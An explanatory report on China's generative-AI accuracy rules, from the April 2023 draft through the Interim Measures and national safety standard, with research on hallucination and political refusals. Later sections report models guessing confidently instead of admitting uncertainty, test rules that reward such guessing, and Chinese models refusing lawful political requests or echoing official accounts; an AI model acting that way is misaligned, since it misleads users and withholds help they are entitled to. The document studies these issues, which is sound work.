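# China's truthfulness and accuracy requirement for generative AI, and whether it can be met

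## The April 2023 draft and what it demanded

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The draft required everything a public service generates to be "true and accurate", and set a similar standard for training data. Companies and lawyers objected that no chatbot could comply. The final rules, the Interim Measures in force since 15 August 2023, require only effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability.

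### The regulator and the technology

The CAC grew out of the Communist Party's propaganda system. *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in May 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online news and content. Since 2018 it has been a single institution directly under the party's Central Committee, with one nameplate for the party and another for the state. It houses the secretariat of a cybersecurity commission chaired by Xi Jinping under its party nameplate, as the China scholar Rogier Creemers told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*. It uses the state nameplate when it writes rules, grants licences and punishes companies. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for breaching three data and security laws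 and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

A chatbot uses a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and then writes a reply piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. This basic procedure does not check whether the reply is true. A hallucination is a false or baseless statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess, like students facing a hard exam question, because training and most tests reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty.

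The April draft relied partly on users to notice and report falsehoods, but the wording of a reply rarely shows that a model is guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested a set of models and found that 75.3% of their wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but 40% of the unhedged answers were still wrong, compared with 64% of the hedged ones.

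OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google soon followed with Bard. Chinese companies quickly followed with their own products. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, according to ETCentric's *Chinese Government Drafts New Rules for Generative AI Tech*. SenseTime showed SenseChat on 10 April, and Alibaba unveiled Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April, the day the draft came out. Alibaba's shares then lost much of that day's early gains, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. All three products were still in test mode, as Quartz noted, so the CAC was proposing rules for a market that had barely opened.

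### Why the CAC wrote a new rule

Two earlier regulations had already addressed much of this. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, grew out of the party's alarm in 2017 over ByteDance's news apps, in which software decided what each reader saw. Article 13, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), forbids providers to generate or synthesise fake news, much as a 2019 regulation on online audio and video had done. The recommendation rules also created a registry in which companies must file details of algorithms able to influence public opinion.

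The rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. The technology company Tencent had promoted this term, a neutral name for the technology behind deepfakes. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) prohibits providers and users from using the technology to make or spread fake news. Providers must review users' inputs and the outputs, and promptly refute rumours when they discover that someone has used the service to produce false information. They must also label generated content that could mislead the public, including chatbot text.

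According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the CAC wrote another regulation three months later because it had designed the deep synthesis rules for faked pictures and voices. It had finished those rules five days before ChatGPT came out. A label tells viewers that a video is artificial, which is most of what they need to know, but a label on a chatbot's answer doesn't tell readers whether the answer is right. The deep synthesis rules also applied only to services delivered over the internet.

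The April draft kept the older requirements for registration, security assessment and labeling, and added a requirement that generated content be true and accurate. The two earlier regulations banned fake news and obliged companies to act against falsehoods they discovered, but neither required every output to be correct. A chatbot that got a date wrong in February 2023 had not broken either regulation by that error alone.

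Article 1 of the draft gives its purpose only as the healthy development and standardised application of generative AI. The official questions and answers on the final rules, which appear in the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, list the spread of false information first among the problems the technology had brought. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, read the draft as a response above all to the danger that someone could use the technology to manipulate public opinion and mobilise people with sensitive or false information, though they also mention fraud, data leaks and defamation. Sheehan too puts control of information first among the CAC's motives, but he credits the scholars and officials who shaped these rules with real concern about social harm. The draft's wording went much further than these concerns, since none of them obviously requires a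 rule against errors such as a wrong date.

### The clauses on truth

The draft had 21 articles and applied to services offered to the public in mainland China. The public could comment on it until 10 May. Five of the articles contained most of the requirements on truth, and DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) prints them in Chinese and English.

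Article 4(4) required that generated content "shall be true and accurate" and that measures be in place to prevent false information. The first requirement is a duty of result, which a company breaches whenever its content is untrue or inaccurate, however careful it was. The second is a duty of conduct, which a company meets by taking suitable steps, even if a falsehood sometimes gets through. Had the draft required only preventive measures, it would have gone little further than the deep synthesis rules. A lenient official might have treated those measures as the whole obligation, but nothing in the text required that reading. "False information" also appeared in Article 4(1), in a list of banned content that was mostly political.

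**Article 7(4)** required providers to be able to ensure the veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, both for the first large round of training and for later tuning. Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, took this as an instruction to fact-check all of the data. To show the scale of that task, Zhang cited Baidu's chief executive, who spoke of trillions of items of web page data at the launch of Ernie Bot. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, wrote in DigiChina's specialist forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* that the clause might push Chinese teams to build better data filters, but that they would more likely struggle to assemble data sets as large as those of their foreign competitors. The four qualities also conflict with each other, since a diverse collection of human writing includes novels, satire and factual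 errors.

Article 5 made the provider responsible for the output as the producer of the content. Chinese law had usually held those who make content directly liable for it, and those who run the service that carries it liable only if they knew or should have known of the violation. Under the draft, a chatbot company could not plead ignorance of what its own model had written. The article also covered companies that let others build on their model through a programming interface. Inside Privacy (2023) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between the firm that supplies the underlying technology and the firm that builds an application on it. Toner found this simplicity appealing but expected problems, because the developer would be liable for its business customers' choices.

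Article 15 covered non-compliant content that a provider discovered or a user reported. The provider had to filter it and, within three months, stop the model from generating it again, by retraining or similar means.

Article 20 set the penalties. Officials were to apply existing laws first, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws had no applicable provision, officials could issue a warning or a public criticism and order a correction by a deadline. If the provider refused, or the circumstances were serious, they were to suspend or terminate the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan ($1,463 to $14,628 by Zhang's conversion). The recommendation algorithm rules set the same range for fines.

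### One false answer, from report to penalty

Suppose a travel app runs on a model that another company rents out through a programming interface. A user asks about an old bridge in her city. The app replies that the bridge collapsed in 2011 and killed nine people, but no such collapse happened.

On a literal reading, the reply breaches Article 4(4) as soon as it appears on her screen, whether or not anybody complains and whatever precautions the two companies took. Article 5 makes the app company the producer of the reply. It also covers the model developer, because the developer provides the interface. The user, who only asked a question, is not a producer.

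She spots the error because she knows the bridge, but a tourist would probably have believed it. She can complain to the app company, which under Article 13 must stop generating the content once it learns of the problem. Article 18 also gives her the right to report the answer to the CAC or another competent department. Zhang expected competitors and the press to be more eager to make such reports than ordinary users, who might not want to lose a favourite chatbot.

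The app company now has to filter its output. It can quickly block replies that pair the bridge's name with a collapse, but retraining the model to prevent a repetition is harder. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that a company could reliably trace such content to its origin or retrain the model so that the content never recurred. The app company doesn't own the model, so it depends on the developer. Sun and Zeng expected firms in that position to use contracts to shift the risk to the developer. Even a retrained model that gets this bridge's history right may invent a disaster for another bridge, which would be a new breach.

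Officials can also use Article 17 to demand a description of the training data. If the data includes a web page with the false story, Article 7(4) applies too. But the model may have assembled the story from accounts of other bridges, in which case no document contains it. Clean data would not have protected either company, because Article 4(4) applies to the output on its own.

If none of the existing statutes applied, regulators would issue a warning or order the company to correct the fault. They would fine the company and suspend the service only if it refused or the case was grave. Even the maximum fine would be trivial for a firm of Alibaba's size, so suspension was the greater threat. If the story spread and officials judged that someone had disturbed public order, Article 20 also allowed police penalties and prosecution.

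Article 15 set a three-month deadline for the repair but did not suspend Article 20 in the meantime, so any leniency would have depended on the officials in charge. Zhang describes the three months as a grace period that could save the authorities from shutting down many products, and the CAC might well have used it that way.

### What the draft left undefined

The bridge is an easy case because everyone can agree that it still stands. Most questions people ask a chatbot are harder to settle, and the draft defined neither "true" nor "accurate". Kimball Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, asked whether an answer must be complete to count as true, since half the relevant facts can mislead as badly as a falsehood. It is also unclear whether an answer counts as true if it was correct when the company trained the model but has since gone out of date, or if experts disagree about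 it.

The draft also set no standard of proof. It did not specify whether officials had to show that an answer was false or the company had to show that it was true, which sources would count as evidence, or whether a single error in a million replies was enough to break the rule. Companies could not be confident that later cases would settle these questions, because the CAC had published so little about DiDi. The officials' technical competence was also uncertain. Sheehan cites a report that when CAC representatives first met companies to discuss their registered algorithms, they showed so little understanding of the details that the companies resorted to metaphors.

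The draft made no exception for content that doesn't claim to be true. Article 2 defined generative AI to include text, images, audio, video and code, and Article 4(4) applied to all of it. If the same user asks for a short story in which the bridge collapses, she wants false sentences, and an official who read the rule literally could object to every one of them. Sheehan said in the forum that the requirement made sense for language models but not for images. The Chinese word for "true" here, 真实, can also mean real or authentic, and a generated photograph of the bridge is never authentic in that sense, however close the resemblance. It is also unclear what the rule would test in code, since a program can fail to run, or run and give the wrong result, and the draft did not specify whether either would make it inaccurate.

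The CAC cannot have meant to outlaw fiction and illustration. Article 16 of the same draft required labels on generated pictures and videos, which would be pointless if every invented picture were already illegal. The drafters must have meant the accuracy requirement to cover only factual claims, but the draft did not state that limit, and a company deciding in April 2023 whether to open its chatbot to the public had only the text to go by.

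## The hallucination objection and the July 2023 revision

Critics soon argued that providers could not obey the April draft, because language models hallucinate. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every answer from a public service must be true and accurate.
2. A model that generates likely text will sometimes state falsehoods.
3. Nobody can check open-ended answers at the scale of a public chatbot.
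4. So no provider can comply.

Zhang made a similar argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk three days after the draft appeared. Zhang wrote that Baidu's Ernie already made factual errors and that the technology in its public form was "simply not able to fully comply". Zhang added that many Chinese lawyers doubted whether officials could enforce the rules effectively as written.

The industry representatives and lawyers whom Sun and Zeng cite separately complained about training data. They asked what standard of authenticity it had to meet, and whether developers could meet that standard when training on open web pages and synthetic data (text written by another model). Sun and Zeng saw a further problem for firms that build on open-source models. Developers often release these models without disclosing all the training data, and other contributors then modify them, so a firm that builds on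 the modified version can't vouch for data it has never seen.

The argument about output depends on a literal reading of Article 4(4). Article 15 gives some support to the softer reading, under which preventive measures were enough, because drafters who allowed three months for retraining must have expected models to go wrong. But that reading gives the words "shall be true and accurate" no effect, and no company could count on officials to ignore them. Officials could still enforce a rule that every provider breaks by choosing which providers to punish.

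### Why true training data does not guarantee true answers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives mathematical support for the claim that models will sometimes state falsehoods. The proof assumes ideal conditions: the training data contains no errors, the world does not change, and the model writes without a user's question that could mislead it. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

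Some of these facts appear many times in the training data and others only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share that appears once to give a good estimate of how much the data has missed. For example, if a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%.

The first and largest round of training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model assigns about the right total probability to facts missing from its training data. But it cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and for most subjects the plausible false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that probability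 goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability, provided that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The term before it is very small when a fact has many plausible false versions. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of what it writes about lunches.

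Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compared writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge, if one counts the answers to which it gives a high probability as valid. They proved that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgment − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

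A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only its first round of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

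Both proofs assume error-free training data, so even full compliance with Article 7(4) would not have prevented breaches of Article 4(4). Cleaning the data is still worthwhile because models also repeat errors in it.

The proofs have limits too. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear often, such as the titles of published articles. *Innovation* (2026) adds that their framework has no notion of truth in the ordinary sense, since it counts anything that occurs in the source of the training data as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is correct, whereas an official applying Article 4(4) would have had to decide whether the statement was true.

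### A model that declines to answer

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is unavoidable. They point out that anyone could build a system that uses a database of vetted answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though few people would use it as a chatbot. It would also have complied with Article 4(4) if officials accepted "I don't know" as accurate.

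Real models can reduce hallucination somewhat by declining more questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about named entities, compared two small models that each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama-3.1-8B declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of the questions, while Gemma-2-9B hallucinated on 58.7%. But caution can also leave many questions unanswered. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

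Refusals can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about concepts that do not exist, reviewed 64 replies in which a model declined to answer and found that 17.2% included false information about something related. A bare "I don't know" avoids this, but models tend to offer some help when they refuse.

Developers have had little reason to train models to decline to answer when unsure. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. A law that treats every false answer as a breach pushes t towards 100%, where the penalty grows without limit and the model should answer only when it is certain.

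### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, each hard enough that only an expert would know the answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer without web search or other tools, and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

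The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct (wrong, partly correct or declined), rather than by all responses. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 20% of its responses were false. A model that gets 90 right and 10 wrong scores 100%, and one that gets 10 right and declines the rest scores zero.

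In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Carbon also had the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. A model can therefore answer most questions correctly and still rarely guess at the others.

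Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of −16 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 in July, meaning it gave 16 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions. It scored seven points higher than its predecessor, entirely because it hallucinated less. OpenAI had made a larger improvement by September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so figures from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

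These numbers show that developers can greatly reduce guessing, so a regulator could require them to do that. Even the best of these models would still break a rule that allowed no errors. The numbers don't measure the share of false answers in everyday use, where most questions are easier and many services search the web before they reply.

### Checking answers at scale

If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and 99.9% are accurate, it gives 100,000 false answers a day. To give only one, it would need to be 99.999999% accurate.

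Human checkers can't solve this problem. Someone who spends one minute on each answer gets through 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need more than 208,000 people working every day, and users would have to wait for their replies. Software is faster but also makes mistakes. A filter that caught 99% of the 100,000 falsehoods would still let 1,000 through and would probably block many true answers.

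Narrow services are easier to check. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate when it works from a supplied document, as in translation or summarising, because a filter can compare each statement with the document. A bank could offer a bot that only repeats approved answers about its own accounts. But Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime were testing general chatbots in April 2023, and the objection holds for those, because no company could have offered one to the public on a large scale and kept every answer true. The draft would therefore have allowed a much smaller industry than the one China was trying to build.

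### What the July text changed

In July, the Chinese central government issued the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They kept much of the draft's structure but changed the wording where the objection was strongest.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Article 4(4): must be true and accurate, with measures to prevent false information | Article 4(5): effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase transparency, accuracy and reliability |
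| Training data | Article 7(4): ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Article 7(4): effective measures to increase the same four qualities |
| Responsibility | Article 5: the provider is the producer of the generated content | Article 9: the provider is a producer of online information content |
| Content that breaks the rules | Article 15: filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Article 14: stop it, remove it, correct the fault by measures such as retraining, and report it; no deadline |
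| Penalties where other laws are silent | Article 20: warning, criticism or correction order, then suspension or termination and a fine | Article 21: warning, criticism or correction order, then suspension |

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the change as a move from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations. That description holds at least for accuracy, and a Chinese court later read the rules the same way.

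Under the draft, the travel app's false answer about a bridge collapse would itself have been the breach. Article 4(5) would instead require officials to ask what the company had done to prevent such answers, for example whether the app looked up sources before replying. That takes more evidence than the answer alone, and Article 19 lets inspectors demand that providers explain the sources of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work.

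How strict the duty is depends largely on the word "effective", which the Interim Measures do not define. A strict official could argue that measures which let a model invent a disaster were plainly not effective, and so in effect restore the duty of result. The reference to the type of service supports a more lenient reading, since it allows a lower standard for a story-writing tool than for one that gives medical advice. The text never mentions hallucination by name. Xu (2026), in *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, argues that neither China nor the European Union has yet developed a legal response aimed specifically at the problem.

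On other points, the revision relaxed the draft less than some summaries suggest. Sun and Zeng write that Article 14 "merely" requires providers to stop, cut off, remove and report illegal content. But the article also requires them to make corrections through measures such as "model optimization training", so the revision kept retraining and removed only the three-month deadline. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, get this right, although they place the deadline in Article 13 of the draft instead of Article 15. They also list a duty to stop generating illegal content among the deletions, but Article 14 includes that duty.

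The bigger change to Article 14 is in when it applies. The draft applied it to any content that broke the rules, which, read literally, included a wrong date. The final version applies it to "illegal content". Sun and Zeng think this probably means the material banned under Article 4(1), a list that still includes false information. If they are right, a company no longer has to retrain its model over an ordinary factual error, but it does if officials classify the error as false information.

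Article 9 did not relax responsibility in the same way. It replaced an undefined term in the draft with one from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which cover those who create, copy or publish material. Sun and Zeng consider the term an awkward fit because a chatbot writes only when a user asks it to. The article also requires a service agreement between provider and user, but the provider cannot use the agreement to avoid its own responsibility.

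The final text dropped the draft's small fine for cases that no other law covered. Sun and Zeng say that it dropped all references to fines, but fines remain possible under existing laws. Article 21, like Article 20 of the draft, directs officials to those laws first, and the CAC had used laws of this kind to fine DiDi.

The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The accuracy requirement in Article 4(5) therefore does not apply to a chatbot that a company's staff use only internally.

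### Why the wording changed

Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies that gave their views during the revision, along with research institutes attached to government ministries. The CAC had written the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final text, including the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The final text cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as one of its legal bases, and Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security.

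The final rules match a known proposal in at least one place. Seven Chinese scholars had asked the CAC to limit security assessments to services that could actually influence public opinion, and Article 17 sets that limit.

The link is weaker for the accuracy clause. Duan and colleagues write that the drafters drew on industry feedback and took account of technical limits, but they quote no drafter. Sun and Zeng say more cautiously that several changes "appear attributable" to such feedback. That inference is reasonable because the new wording removes exactly what the critics had called impossible. But the change does not prove that the CAC accepted the critics' argument, because agencies that promote industry could have wanted a softer rule whatever they thought about hallucination.

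In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) see the aim as balancing development and security, and they point to the longer lists of agencies and laws. They also note that Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies the day before the rules came out on 13 July. But according to Sun and Zeng, the CAC had approved the final version internally on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed. Unless drafting continued after that, the premier's meeting could not have influenced the new wording, because it took place seven weeks after the approval.

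## Safety standards and the political meaning of accuracy

The Interim Measures required providers to take "effective" measures on accuracy but set no threshold for compliance. The tests came from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), released in October of that year, returned to the strict wording that the CAC had just given up, providing that a model's output "shall not contain erroneous content". Four months later, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required only technical measures to "reduce the erroneous content". Like the CAC, the committee had moved from a duty of result to a duty of conduct.

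The final national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), keeps the 2024 wording. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

### How providers test data and answers

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", mostly political ones such as inciting subversion or separatism. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate content and unhelpful content.

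Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, a provider checks a random sample and may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to the first 29 risks, which don't include inaccurate content, so a website full of wrong dates could pass. The provider then filters everything it has collected. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the total, of which 98% must pass.

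Accuracy matters more for the labelled examples that teach a model particular tasks. Staff must check a sample from every batch. They redo the batch if they find inaccurate labels and discard it if they find illegal content.

For the model's answers, the provider writes banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
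| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for software checks | At least 90% of answers |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions, with at least 20 on each political or discrimination risk | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of a list of topics, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

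The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any filter removes or changes it. In the refusal tests, the model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones.

A provider therefore can't pass by making its chatbot silent about China. The model has to answer ordinary questions about the political system and history, and its answers have to avoid the 31 risks. The refusal tests measure only whether the model answers, while testers use the 2,000-question bank to judge the content of its answers.

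### Where inaccurate content fits

The standard defines inaccurate content as content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". It lists this risk under services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. On that wording, a general chatbot's mistake about a film star's birthday is outside the category. But the question bank instructions require every provider to cover all 31 risks, with at least 20 questions on this one. The standard does not resolve this mismatch, but the more natural reading is that the drafters had specialised services in mind and every chatbot still faces some questions about inaccuracy.

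Those questions have little effect on the result. If a bank of 2,000 contains the minimum of 20, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten. Even if the sample included all 20 and the model got every one wrong, it could still score 98%. The same arithmetic applies to other single risks, but the eight political risks together account for at least 400 questions, a fifth of the smallest permitted bank.

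The separate clause on accuracy applies to every service but has no score. Assessors check whether the company's internal rules mention accuracy and whether its technical plans include measures to improve it. A company could pass without showing how often its chatbot is right.

One clause may even make models less accurate. A model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or try to elicit illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". The standard does not specify whether "I don't know" counts as a refusal. If it does, a model that admits it doesn't know the answers to questions about obscure points of Chinese history could fail the test of permitted questions, while a model that guesses confidently would pass.

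How the rules apply to the travel app's invented bridge collapse depends on how an assessor classifies it. One assessor could treat it as an ordinary error, which the company has a general duty to reduce. Another could call it "false and harmful information", because a report of nine deaths might alarm the public. That risk is in the political group, along with subversion and terrorism.

### From test results to registration

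Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as the standard for that assessment. Under the document, a provider tests itself or hires an outside agency, records whether it meets each requirement, and submits the report when it files. If it tests itself, at least three responsible people normally sign the report, including the company's legal representative. A provider that falls short explains why and how it plans to comply, and its report concludes that it "partially" meets the requirements. The document does not specify what officials do with such a report.

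The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding, but officials use it when they decide whether to register a service. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the May 2024 draft, reports that almost every developer tests its own model. Applicants hand over their labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials then test the model themselves, and their tests may differ from those in the standard.

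Those tests may also be harder. According to the technology company NetEase, cited by Bit Wise, provincial CAC offices often expect higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show that their models refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the process sound demanding, but its account fits a system in which meeting the written standard doesn't guarantee approval.

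Services can still reach the market under this process. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), cite CAC figures that 238 generative AI services completed the filing in 2024. They also cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams auditing the models concentrated on answers to politically sensitive questions. If that is right, a politically unacceptable answer about Taiwan is a far greater risk to a provider than a wrong date.

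### False information as a political category

Article 4(1) of the April draft required generated content to reflect socialist core values and listed what it could not contain. The list included "false information" alongside subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, and ended with content that might disturb the economic or social order.

The Interim Measures kept the list but reworded it. "False information" became "false and harmful information", given as one example of the content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. This is narrower, since a minor mistake about a date is false but hard to call harmful. The drafters also dropped the open-ended phrase about disturbing order, but added content that harms national security or the nation's image, or that undermines social stability. The final article is therefore more lenient than the draft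 on simple errors, but hardly more so on political content.

Neither text defines falsehood or names an independent body to decide what is false. The CAC and other state agencies apply the rule, so a provider has a strong reason to treat the official account of an event as true. If officials deny that something happened, they may consider a chatbot's accurate report of it to be false information. The provider can avoid this risk by having the model omit the event or repeat the official account.

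One answer that Pan and Xu collected follows this logic closely. When they asked a Chinese model about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, it replied that there was "no official information in China" identifying him as one. The reply treats the lack of official recognition as a reason to doubt a well-documented fact.

Other observers see political control as the main purpose of the tests. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the May 2024 draft as *Cybersecurity Technology*, with a note that the standard mainly aims to stop content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The note's examples include criticism of the party's monopoly on power, but also bullying, hate speech and defamation. Bit Wise calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line" and points out that the forbidden questions and the keyword list cover only the political and discrimination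 risks.

There is also a good case that the accuracy requirement protects the public. Fraudsters use generated voices and messages to steal money, a false claim about a medicine can injure someone who believes it, and a fabricated disaster report can cause panic. Even a government that wanted only to prevent these harms would need some rule against false information. The standard's provisions on medical and financial services fit that purpose, as do its tests for privacy breaches and copyright infringement. The 5% limit on refusing permitted questions also discourages companies from censoring more than officials demand.

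The accuracy clause, Article 4(5), is also separate from the political ban in Article 4(1), and it mentions neither socialist values nor state security. A provider can work towards accuracy without making political judgements, by having the model look up sources or flag uncertain answers. The critique is therefore much stronger against Article 4(1) and the tests' weighting of politics than against the accuracy clause.

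The two duties still conflict when an accurate answer is also forbidden. Refusing to answer is the easiest way to satisfy both, because a bare refusal contains neither banned content nor a false statement. Repeating an incorrect official account would avoid trouble under Article 4(1) but make the service less accurate. The Interim Measures don't specify which duty comes first, though the test scores clearly suggest an order.

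### How Chinese models answer political questions

A model can withhold information by refusing to answer, leaving out something important, or stating a falsehood. Users usually notice a refusal, but the other two are hard to detect for someone who doesn't already know the subject.

Pan and Xu measured all three to some degree. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking most models each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section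 of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suspect the reason was nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

High refusal rates alone do not show political control, since a model may just be cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this with ten models. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, and compared four Chinese models with four American ones. The gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But randomly reassigning the models to the two groups produced a gap at least that large about 24% of the time (p = 0.243), and the difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. The result is weak evidence that Chinese models as a group are especially likely to refuse political requests.

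A second experiment gave a much clearer result. The team wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. General caution can't explain the gap of about 62 points between China and the foreign democracy, because the requests were otherwise identical. In one case, the model Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

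The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved mobilising other people, at 59.7% compared with 32.6% for requests that only expressed an opinion. The rate rose even when the activity supported the government. They still refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise anyone. In a separate task, three of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time, so an inability to tell the difference does not explain their refusals.

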